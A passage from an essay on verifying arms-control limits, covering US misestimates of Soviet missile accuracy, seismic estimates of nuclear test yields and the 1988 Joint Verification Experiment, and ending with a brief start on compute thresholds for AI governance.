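Some of the Soviet accuracy figures may be specifications or planning figures instead of measurements. Soviet officials recorded a "maximum error", 2.7 times the standard deviation of the misses, which Podvig divided by 2.3 to get a CEP. Multiplying his results by 2.3 gives suspiciously round numbers, such as 1.5 kilometres for the first SS-19 and 500 metres for the missiles of the late 1980s. The best check is a plot of where individual warheads fell in tests of the improved SS-17, which gives a CEP of about 400 metres. Podvig reports that the other two improved missiles performed similarly.

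Those tests also covered only about 6,300 kilometres, while a wartime flight to an American missile base would have covered 8,000 to 9,000. Podvig lacked the details needed to correct for the difference. Errors usually grow with distance, so a correction would probably show that the missiles were less accurate and the American estimates further off.

Garthoff's history conflicts with these records on one point. He writes that American analysts underestimated Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s and overestimated it from 1977. The claim about the early 1970s is wrong for the missiles with MIRVs if their true CEP was 650 to 700 metres. Garthoff relied heavily on a 1989 CIA review, whose writers probably had to compare old American estimates with newer ones. That comparison could not reveal a mistake repeated in the newer estimates.

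### The revision of the SS-19

American analysts later corrected part of the error themselves. *CIA Downgrades Estimate of Soviet SS-19* (Michael Gordon, July 1985) reported that the CIA had raised its estimate of the missile's CEP by "better than a third", to about 400 metres. The New York Times' *U.S. Study Finds a Soviet ICBM Is Less of a Threat* (1985) reported an increase from about 1,000 to 1,300 feet (roughly 305 to 395 metres). Another account, which Podvig cites, puts the earlier estimate at only 220 metres. The accounts agree closely on the new figure, which falls within the range in the Soviet records.

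This is good evidence that remote monitoring can work, because the CIA reached the figure long before Podvig had access to Kataev's papers. But Garthoff dates the reassessment of Soviet accuracy to an early 1984 estimate, more than six years after the first tests of the improved missiles.

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) rejected the revision in a footnote. The New York Times reported that American agencies generally used the same observations of Soviet tests but interpreted them differently. A former national security official told the newspaper that the revision "shakes my confidence in our ability to know what the Soviets are doing".

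The correction also seems to have been incomplete. Officials still described the SS-18 as accurate enough to threaten American silos, although according to the Soviet records its improved version had a CEP of 370 metres, about the same as the SS-19's.

### What the error meant for a silo

The formula used earlier for the SS-19 rests on two assumptions. A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes within a lethal radius *R*, and its errors along and across the line of flight follow the same bell-shaped distribution, centred on the target. The chance that it lands farther away than some distance *r* is then *e*^(−*r*²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation in each direction. By definition this chance is one half when *r* equals the CEP. Using this to replace σ gives the probability of destroying the silo:

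*P* = 1 − 0.5^((*R*/CEP)²)

If *R* is 300 metres, as before, and the CEP is 250 metres, *R*/CEP is 1.2 and one warhead has a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo. The probability that two perfectly reliable warheads both fail is 0.37², so together they have about an 86 percent chance. If the CEP is 370 metres, one warhead has a 37 percent chance and two have about 60 percent. An attack with two warheads on each of 1,000 silos would leave about 140 silos intact with the smaller CEP and 400 with the larger.

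The table below applies the formula to the American estimates and the Soviet records, again with *R* at 300 metres and two reliable warheads per silo.

| Missiles and date of estimate | American CEP estimate | Chance of destroying a silo | CEP in Soviet records | Chance of destroying a silo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First versions, 1974 | 470 m | 43% | 650–700 m | 22–26% |
| First versions, after 1976 | 400 m | 54% | 650–700 m | 22–26% |
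| Improved versions, after the 1977 tests | 220–280 m | 80–92% | 350–430 m | 49–64% |
| Improved SS-19, mid-1980s | about 400 m | 54% | 350–430 m | 49–64% |

The lethal radius, *R*, is also uncertain, because it depends on the strength of the silo and the yield of the warhead. The chances at 250 and 370 metres would be 97 and 80 percent if *R* were 400 metres, and 59 and 33 percent if it were 200 metres. According to the Soviet records, the SS-19's warheads had a yield of 0.4 megatons. That yield would reduce *R* from 300 to about 280 metres, and the chance at 370 metres from 60 to 55 percent.

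Missiles also fail, and with the 85 percent reliability that Podvig assumes, the chances drop from 86 to 79 percent at 250 metres and from 60 to 53 percent at 370 metres. Neither calculation allows for fratricide, in which the first explosion destroys or deflects the second warhead.

Podvig made a fuller calculation for the whole Soviet force. In 1981 American agencies had estimated that two warheads had a 75 to 80 percent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, and that this would rise to about 90 percent by the mid-1980s. Using the Soviet figures for accuracy and yield, Podvig found that the Soviet force barely reached the 75 to 80 percent level in 1991. His model is simpler than the agencies', but it reproduced their results when he entered their accuracies and yields, so the gap comes from the inputs.

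### What the estimates influenced

The estimates of 1977 and 1978 supported a belief that the United States faced a "window of vulnerability". From around 1980, the Soviet Union would supposedly be able to destroy most American land-based missiles, until the United States had new ones to restore the balance. In one official projection from this time, only about 17 of 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive an attack in 1988. The Defense Department told Congress that "a substantial threat to our Minuteman will exist" by the early 1980s.

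Supporters of the MX, a large new American ICBM with ten warheads, used the same estimates. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger often cited the accuracy of the SS-18 and SS-19, arguing that the United States needed the MX to match their ability to destroy silos. The Air Force had begun work on the MX before the 1977 tests, so the estimates strengthened an existing case for the missile.

The new estimates also affected SALT II. The Carter administration at first concentrated on limiting the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile. Walter Slocombe, a Defense Department official under Carter, told Gordon that the estimates made the administration more willing to accept a Soviet suggestion for a single limit on all land-based missiles with MIRVs, including the SS-19. That limit was set at 820. If Slocombe was right, an overestimate of a quality that the treaty did not limit helped determine which missiles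 the treaty counted. The New York Times reports that Soviet resistance also led the Americans to stop trying to limit the missiles' destructive power.

The revision had less effect than the original estimate. In February 1985, about a year after the reassessment, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still told Congress that the best SS-18s and SS-19s could destroy most hardened targets, possibly because they agreed with the DIA. Officials told the New York Times that the change mattered little, because the SS-18 force alone carried about 3,000 warheads, or three for every Minuteman silo. One suggested that the change might even help the MX by answering critics who said the missile would be an easy target in a fixed silo.

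The old estimates were enough to show that the alarm was excessive. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft used them and still rejected the idea of a window of vulnerability, because American submarines and bombers could retaliate even if most of the silos were lost. American agencies had made the same point ten years earlier. The error in the CEP estimates made the Soviet threat to silos look worse, but people who feared a Soviet first strike also had to believe that Soviet leaders would accept retaliation from the rest of the American force.

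Team B's panel on objectives did believe something close to this. Interviews with former Soviet officials, which a Pentagon contractor compiled in 1995, suggest the panel was wrong. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (William Burr and Svetlana Savranskaya, 2009) reports the contractor's conclusion that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness, partly because they overlooked how often Soviet weapons industries produced more than the armed forces wanted. The officials were describing their own conduct years later, and Andrew Marshall, whose Pentagon office had sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with it. But their account agrees with Podvig's documents, in which Soviet planners put most of their effort into surviving an attack.

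Garthoff lists many Team B predictions that failed, including that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, when it had 235. Some analysts still defend the panel's criticism of how the agencies worked, though. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the panel's report, argues, perhaps correctly, that American intelligence still suffers from faults such as rivalry between agencies and the habit of studying each weapon in isolation.

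### Errors in both directions

Like the accuracy estimates, American estimates of the strength of Soviet silos appear to have been too high. According to a study of American nuclear planning that Podvig cites, a NATO target list implies that Western planners thought some silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or much more. In the Soviet records, the strongest silos could withstand 1,500, and about 40 percent of all Soviet silos in 1979 could withstand no more than 150.

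Garthoff also reports that from 1974 to 1986 American analysts expected new Soviet strategic weapons to be deployed earlier or in larger numbers than they were. They overestimated the initial deployment of 10 of 17 systems and underestimated only one. If the 11 errors had been independent and equally likely to go either way, the probability of at least 10 overestimates would have been less than 1 percent. The errors were not independent, since the same agencies made all the estimates on similar assumptions, but the tendency to overestimate is hard to dismiss as chance.

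Over a longer period, the estimates erred in both directions. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite, American agencies predicted that it could have up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961, but it had four. In 1964 they predicted 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, and the actual number was 1,371. By 1964 satellites allowed the agencies to count existing launchers accurately, but their forecasts were too low because analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would settle for enough missiles to deter an attack rather than match the American force.

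In the mid-1950s the agencies overestimated the future Soviet heavy bomber force and underestimated the medium bomber force. They predicted 700 to 800 heavy bombers, which could reach the United States, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than about 150, apart from some 50 tankers. They predicted about 700 medium bombers, which mainly threatened Europe and Asia, but the Soviet Union had more than twice that number by 1960. Garthoff attributes these errors to mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival shares one's own priorities. American planners cared most about attacks on the United States and expected Soviet planners to do the same.

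Those errors were about numbers, but in two Japanese cases the error was to underestimate quality. In the early 1930s Japan's navy developed the Type 93 torpedo, which burned its fuel with pure oxygen instead of compressed air. It could carry a warhead of almost half a tonne about 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots, while the main American destroyer torpedo could travel about 5.5 kilometres at a similar speed. No naval treaty restricted torpedoes, so the improvement was permitted. During the fighting around Guadalcanal in 1942, some American officers blamed submarines for hits by torpedoes that Japanese destroyers had fired from far away. The US Navy understood the weapon's range only after recovering and examining examples in 1943.

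Japan also hid the size of the guns on the battleship *Yamato*. The Washington treaty had limited battleship guns to 16 inches, but Japan had left the treaty system by the time it began building the ship in 1937. It armed *Yamato* with 18.1-inch guns and gave them a false designation implying a calibre of about 16 inches. American intelligence believed the ship had 16-inch guns for most of the war. The Admiralty had been too confident in thinking there could be no real doubt about the size of a rival's guns, at least when a government was determined to hide it.

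The Soviet Union cheated outright on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which prohibits states from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were right to suspect a violation, but they badly underestimated its scale until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

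American analysts underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the Gulf War of 1991 and overestimated them before the invasion of 2003. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets, and foreign intelligence had missed most of that effort. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

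The surprise of 1991 contributed to the error of 2002, because analysts had learned not to take a lack of evidence as reassurance. Iraq's obstruction of inspections seemed to confirm the analysts' fears, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed them because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Team B had reasoned much like these analysts in 1976. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way to detect submarines without sound and regarded that as ominous, but no such threat emerged.

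Garthoff suggests that the accuracy estimates followed the same course, and that analysts were partly overcompensating for earlier underestimates. The Soviet records make this doubtful for CEP itself, since the earlier figures also overstated the missiles' accuracy. His explanation is more convincing for the general mood, because the failure to predict the missile build-up of the 1960s had damaged confidence in the agencies.

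In these cases, foreign analysts mostly underestimated weapons they did not know to look for, such as the Type 93 and Iraq's electromagnets. They tended to overestimate programmes they were already watching and feared, such as the SS-19 and Iraq's weapons in 2002. *Yamato* does not fit this rough pattern, because foreign navies knew Japan was building a battleship and still underestimated its guns. A government therefore cannot correct its estimates by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

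### Which errors people remember

All these cases are famous because someone got something wrong, so they cannot show how often estimates are right. Abbot Smith, a senior official in the CIA office that drafted the National Intelligence Estimates, tried to work out a score and found it impossible. He wrote around 1969, in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, that the estimates of the previous two decades contained at least 25,000 separate judgements. Most were too easy to deserve credit, and many concerned events that never had a chance to occur. If he counted only the important judgements, he would have to decide which ones were important.

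Smith also noticed that senior officials judged all the estimates by the two or three that mattered most to them, and that their strongest comments were almost always complaints. One of the successes he listed, which has attracted little attention, was a 1965 prediction by American agencies that the Soviet Union could deploy MIRVs between 1970 and 1975. It did so in 1974. Later estimates, made with more data, gave dates that were too early.

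He claimed that no important new Soviet weapon had appeared in the previous 15 or 20 years without some warning in an estimate. His list of examples supports this, although he chose the examples and had helped produce the estimates. But the list mostly covers predictions of whether and when a weapon would appear, which is easier to predict than how well it would perform. The list's clearest forecast of quality was too low. The agencies expected a new Soviet submarine to carry 6 to 12 missiles with a range of about 1,000 nautical miles, but it carried 16 with an estimated range of 1,300.

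Secrecy also affects which estimates historians can check. They need both the estimate and a reliable record of the truth, which usually becomes available through a war, a defection or the collapse of a government. The Soviet accuracy figures became available because one official's papers reached an archive in California. American censors removed the charts of Soviet missile capability from the estimates issued after 1979 before releasing them. Historians therefore cannot calculate a typical error for estimates of hidden quality. For Soviet CEP, the one quality with a reasonably good record, the true figure was often about one and a half times the estimate. By the rule that relates accuracy to yield, that error is equivalent to overstating the warhead's explosive power more than threefold.

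## Estimates of nuclear test yields and the experiment that checked them

SALT never limited missile accuracy, so American analysts could misjudge it for years without accusing the Soviet Union of breaking a treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in July 1974, did limit explosive yield. It banned underground tests of nuclear weapons above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union announced the yields of very few of its tests, so American seismologists had to estimate them from abroad. A systematic error in their method could make a lawful test look like a violation.

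The limit had little to do with what seismologists could measure. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Kissinger then raised the offer to 150 at Defense Secretary James Schlesinger's insistence. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three limits, and the highest interfered least with American weapons.

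The treaty's limit on the size of each explosion did not take effect until the spring of 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the limit, and American officials assumed that the Soviet Union was doing something similar. Over the next 14 years, the two countries carried out about 500 tests. The treaty left designers free to improve their warheads below the limit.

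### From ground motion to yield

An underground explosion sends out P waves, which are pulses of compression that travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. A seismologist measures the largest ground motion in the first few seconds, *A*, and the time one cycle of the wave takes, *T*. The body-wave magnitude is

*m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*

where *C* corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. The logarithm is to base 10, so ground motion ten times larger adds one unit. Seismologists average the results from many stations to get one magnitude for the test.

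They then convert magnitude to yield, *Y*, in kilotons, with a second formula:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

Wave theory does not give *a* and *b* precisely enough, so seismologists fit them to explosions of known yield, a process called calibration. American seismologists mostly used their own country's tests in Nevada. The government kept its values of *a* and *b* secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a relation for the larger Nevada tests that amounts to *m* = 3.96 + 0.8 log *Y*. Under this relation, a 150-kiloton test in Nevada has a magnitude of about 5.70, and an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third.

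### Hot rock under Nevada

The formula gives the wrong yield when seismologists apply it to a place with different geology. Nevada lies in a young, active region where the crust is stretching, and the rock deep below it is unusually hot and may be partly molten. This rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, stands on old, cold, hard rock that transmits the waves with little loss. The same explosion therefore has a higher measured magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, put the difference, which seismologists call the bias, at 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude.

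If the difference is 0.35, a 150-kiloton Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.05 instead of 5.70. An analyst who uses the Nevada formula calculates log *Y* = (6.05 − 3.96)/0.8, or about 2.61, and concludes that the yield was about 410 kilotons. If *b* were 0.75 instead of 0.8, the answer would be about 440. The formula overestimates every yield at the Soviet site by a factor of 10^(0.35/*b*), so a series of lawful tests near the limit would all appear to break it by a wide margin.

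American scientists had an early warning of this bias in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. The heat escaping from the ground in Nevada and the slow speed of seismic waves there also pointed to hot rock below. By the early 1970s the bias was fairly well established, but its exact size at the Soviet site remained uncertain because no American knew the true yield of a suitable Soviet test.

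### Accusations and corrections

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's seismic monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration later protested privately, and the Soviet government firmly denied exceeding the limit. In 1977 the centre's scientific advisers agreed unanimously that its formula needed a correction for the bias, but they recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2 and say that the evidence already supported at least 0.40.

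The table below shows how a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would appear with different corrections, using the Nevada relation above.

| Correction applied | Apparent yield if the true difference is 0.35 | Apparent yield if the true difference is 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 410 kt | 550 kt |
| 0.20 | 230 kt | 310 kt |
| 0.35 | 150 kt | 200 kt |
| 0.45 | 110 kt | 150 kt |

With the official correction, a lawful test at the limit would appear to exceed it by at least 50 percent. The advisers' caution was understandable, but it belonged in verification, when a government decides how much risk of missing a violation to accept. The advisers instead built it into the measurement, where a reader of the resulting yields could not see it.

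The Reagan administration then repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. It could also point to the largest magnitudes at the Kazakh site, which rose from about 5.8 just after the limit took effect to about 6.2 within a few years. That rise implies that yields roughly tripled. If the first tests were at the 150-kiloton limit, the later ones were at about 470 kilotons. But if the later ones were at the limit, the first were at about 47 kilotons, and the Soviet Union had started well below what was allowed. The Office of Technology Assessment offered an innocent explanation for the increase, that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from its Arctic site. P-wave magnitudes were a good measure of the relative change in yields but left the actual yields uncertain, and American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy had much the same limitation.

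Officials also emphasized random error. They told Congress that seismic estimates were good to a factor of two, so a test that appeared to be 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But 300 is the edge of that range, and a real 300-kiloton test would have less than one chance in 40 of appearing to be within the limit. A 200-kiloton test would have about a one-in-five chance, and five in a row would have about one chance in 2,500 of all appearing lawful. Random error is therefore unlikely to hide a programme of tests above the limit. A systematic error is more dangerous because it shifts every estimate in the same direction, so averaging over more tests does not remove it.

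In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, repeated the charge of a likely Soviet violation. Asked why, he said the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This is a weak argument, because a poor measurement is not evidence of either violation or compliance.

### A second kind of wave

Seismologists could check the P-wave estimates with Rayleigh waves, which travel along the Earth's surface and mostly avoid the hot rock beneath Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the two methods on 33 Soviet explosions. Without a correction, the P waves gave yields three to four times larger than the surface waves did. The two methods agreed fairly well after Evernden and Marsh subtracted 0.35 from the P-wave magnitudes for the Arctic site and 0.45 for the Kazakh site.

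Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University had published the surface-wave measurements in *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984). An explosion can release stress already stored in the surrounding rock, which distorts surface waves, so they relied on tests at the Kazakh site that had released little. They used these tests to derive a formula for estimating yield from P waves at the site, then applied it to the other tests there. The estimated yields of the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were nearly equal, all close to 150 kilotons.

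The clustering is strong evidence that the Soviet Union was observing a ceiling. A country that observes a limit will often test just below it, and there is no other obvious reason to stop at the same size seven times. But the clustering doesn't show how high the ceiling was, so Sykes and Cifuentes still needed explosions of known yield elsewhere to estimate it. Evernden and Marsh, who also thought the Soviet Union was complying, calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for its largest recent tests. They suspected that small errors in the formula had made this figure too high, and expected seismologists to find them.

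Evernden and Marsh also tried to find the bias without seismology. American intelligence had estimated from other evidence that new Soviet missile warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. For five large tests at the Arctic site before the limit took effect, a correction of 0.2 gives yields of 600 to 800 kilotons, which matched no known Soviet warhead, while a correction of 0.35 gives 400 to 500 kilotons. Records that Podvig later published list the SS-19's warheads at 400 kilotons, which fits the larger correction, although no outsider has shown that the five tests were of that warhead.

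Their other comparison is less convincing. They assumed that Soviet designers had tested roughly the same mix of large and small devices as the Americans, and found that the two patterns matched best if the bias was large. The same kind of mirror-imaging had misled American analysts about Soviet bombers.

Each side suspected the other of political motives. To a sceptic the corrections could look convenient, since each one lowered the estimated yields of Soviet tests without any new facts about the tests. Robert Barker, a Defense Department official who led the American team in the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields and were extrapolating from distant geology. Some in Washington also speculated that Soviet tests had grown at the same time as the official American method changed. Van der Vink and Paine, in turn, accused opponents of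 a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainty in the estimates and then calling it a fatal flaw of seismic methods.

Barker was right that the data came from elsewhere, but his government had turned down chances to get better data. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, which seemed willing to accept them, but the White House rejected the plan.

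The critics of the official figures were a small group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, Sykes had sat on its advisory panel, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Kazakh site. The best support came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons and had no stake in clearing the Soviet Union. In statistical studies, it found that Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment also reported that about as many American tests as Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit when analysts applied the same method to both.

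### The Joint Verification Experiment

Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX, which requires access to the test site. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into the hole. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up, and equipment on the surface records how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so analysts can estimate the yield from milliseconds of data.

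The administration called CORRTEX a direct measurement of yield and said it was accurate to a factor of 1.3. But CORRTEX, like seismic methods, infers yield from the motion of rock, using a formula derived from American tests. For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance to the device changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods could be as accurate as CORRTEX once the Soviet test site was calibrated.

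CORRTEX also could not detect unannounced tests, so it could not help verify a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw this as a virtue because time spent on CORRTEX delayed such a ban. Van der Vink and Paine treat his remark as proof of a strategy of delay. The remark is good evidence of what those officials thought, but it does not make the measurements less useful.

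In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each would measure one explosion at the other's test site. They called this the Joint Verification Experiment and set the planned yields between 100 and 150 kilotons. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for the first test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to the Shagan River area of the Kazakh site for the second on 14 September. Both countries measured the yields with cables at the sites and with seismometers at a distance. Each also gave the other the yields of five of its past tests.

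Neither government published the results, but newspapers obtained some of them. According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at between 155 and 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, but the State Department said the test had complied. A week later the Soviet news agency TASS pointed out the irony and reported that Soviet seismologists had measured 140 kilotons from far away. The test probably did comply, because 155 and 163 are both well within a factor of 1.3 of 140. The Reagan administration had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt when their estimated yields were above the limit.

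The Soviet test mattered more for the old dispute. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, cites a New York Times report that the yield measured 115 kilotons with the American cable and 122 with the Soviet cable. Sykes and a colleague had found that these figures agreed with a P-wave formula based on explosions elsewhere and corrected for the bias. Jih, Wagner and Shumway (1993), in *Statistical Study of Soviet Nuclear Explosions*, estimated the yield at 112 kilotons from the first motion of the P waves, and the bias at 0.35 for tests between 100 and 150 kilotons.

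| Test | Measured at the site | Estimated from seismic waves |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, August 1988 | 155–163 kt | 140 kt (Soviet estimate) |
| Shagan River, September 1988 | 115 kt (American), 122 kt (Soviet) | 112 kt (Jih and colleagues) |

Some uncertainty remained. If CORRTEX was accurate only to within a factor of 1.3, the American reading of 115 kilotons was compatible with any yield from about 90 to 150. Sykes and his colleague also got a figure as high as 145 from surface waves. But if the true difference was 0.35, the official correction of the late 1970s would have made a test of about 118 kilotons look like one of about 180, and the readings from both cables were inconsistent with 180.

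In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging likely violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. That June the two presidents signed new verification rules, which allowed each side to measure the other's larger tests at the test site. The Senate consented to the treaty unanimously on 25 September, and it came into force in December. The Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test, on 24 October, so no Soviet test took place under the new rules.

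The experiment probably made ratification easier, but improving relations would have helped anyway. The Bush administration also had its own reason to want the treaty ratified, because it had insisted on ratification before considering any further limits on testing.

### What cooperation added

The seismologists needed a Soviet explosion of known size to reduce the error in their correction for geology. Better seismometers could not have settled the argument, because they would not have reduced this error. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that magnitudes from single stations typically scatter by up to 0.15 after routine corrections. Averaging 50 independent stations reduces the error from this scatter to about 0.02, or 6 percent in yield. But if the correction for geology is wrong by 0.15, the yield is still wrong by about 54 percent, however many stations contribute.

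The treaty's original protocol required each side to announce the yields of two tests in each distinct testing area once ratification was complete. Many experts doubted the value of these figures because the protocol gave neither side a way to check them. A state that had been cheating could understate the yields it declared, which would make its past violations look lawful. In 1988 American scientists used their own cable to measure the yield of the Soviet test, so they did not have to rely on a Soviet declaration.

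One trusted measurement also made other data more useful. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of many tests carried out up to 1972. Sykes compared the three largest from Shagan River with a formula he had fitted without them. They lay very close to it, and he concluded that the published figures were nearly correct. Unlike most intelligence, a calibration also applies to earlier events, because the rock under a test site does not change. Seismologists could therefore recalculate the yields of the 1970s tests that had caused the original accusations. By Sykes's formula, *m* = 4.48 + 0.79 log *Y*, a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2 had a yield of about 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh's relation gives about 175, even with their larger correction.

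The calibration applied to only one place. Sykes found that the same explosion would produce somewhat different magnitudes in different parts of Shagan River and divided the area into three. Jih and colleagues found a smaller variation. The Arctic site had no joint measurement.

The method also depended on favourable conditions. Both governments wanted to know the yield, and a cable could measure it without revealing much about the weapon. Measuring missile accuracy jointly would have been far harder, because the results would have revealed how well each side could attack silos. Proposals for rival governments to test AI models jointly face a similar difficulty. The seismologists also had the advantage that neither government could alter the geology between tests.

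### A ban on explosions of any size

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and bans nuclear explosions everywhere. It has not come into force because 44 named countries must ratify it first, and not all of them have. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The major nuclear powers have nevertheless said they observe moratoriums on testing.

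A ban on nuclear explosions still allows countries to improve their warheads. Designers may use computer simulations, which they check against records of earlier tests. They may also conduct subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States considers laser fusion permissible too. In December 2022 its National Ignition Facility released 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet, about the energy of 0.75 kilograms of TNT. These methods favour countries with records of many tests. The United States can check its simulations against more than 1,000 past tests, while China has about 45.

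The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets the ban as "zero yield", meaning that it prohibits any explosive experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, even if the reaction releases less energy than the chemical explosives around it. Under this interpretation, verifiers must determine whether a very small experiment included any chain reaction, rather than estimate the size of an explosion as they did under the 1974 treaty. Seismic waves carry little information about whether such a reaction occurred.

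American officials have questioned whether Russia and China keep to the zero-yield standard. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia "probably" did not. When questioned, he said only that Russia was capable of carrying out tests that produce a nuclear yield, but in June his agency stated that Russia had carried them out. Russia denied it. The State Department expressed concern in its 2020 compliance report about activity at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, but did not claim that a test had occurred there.

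In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, made the accusation against China specific. He told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China rejected the claim. A colleague of DiNanno's later said that a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event on the day of the alleged test.

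The treaty is not in force, but its organisation already runs most of the planned monitoring network. The network monitors waves in the ground, the oceans and the air. According to *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test*, the plan also includes 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, and at least half of them can detect the radioactive xenon that may leak from an underground explosion. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, including the first in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

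Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation, said that the network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on that date in 2020, and that it could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The Kazakh station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for analysts to determine their cause.

Sykes's formula gives a rough idea of how small they were. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about six or seven tonnes, which a mine could easily use in ordinary blasting. The formula came from much larger explosions at a different site, and no foreign team has calibrated Lop Nur, so the figure could be badly wrong. Even an accurate figure would not show whether the source was nuclear. The network's findings are therefore evidence against a fairly large, ordinary test, but almost no evidence for or against a very small one. The United States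 may have better evidence from other sources, but it has not published enough for outsiders to judge.

On-site inspections could help, but the treaty allows them only after it comes into force. A smaller step, similar to the 1988 experiment, would be for countries to observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US agency that maintains nuclear weapons, said the United States was open to hosting such observers if other countries did the same. A detector close to the experiment could count the neutrons released by a chain reaction, which a distant seismometer cannot detect. The count might also reveal something about the design, so the hosts would have to agree on equipment that showed only whether a chain reaction had occurred.

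## Statistical studies of AI progress at a fixed amount of computing

Like the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, most proposals to limit AI would cap size, in this case the computing that goes into a model, and leave developers free to find better ways to use that computing. Several groups' estimates of these gains range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

### Why limits would fall on computing

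Developers need chips, data and methods to train an AI model. BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* explains that chips are the easiest of these to govern. Data and methods are information, which a developer can copy or hide. The largest AI supercomputers contain tens of thousands of chips, in data centres that satellites can usually detect. The chip supply chain is also narrow. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips.

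The usual unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every piece of text it learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 2.4 trillion pieces of text therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats the total computing used to train a model as a rough proxy for what the model can do. The European Union's AI Act and a former US executive order both used a compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), to select models for closer scrutiny. The EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP. According to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI, an auditor can check the total after training and compare it across developers. Epoch AI adds that the proxy worked reasonably well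 when officials drafted the Act. At that time, 90 to 99 percent of training computing went into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

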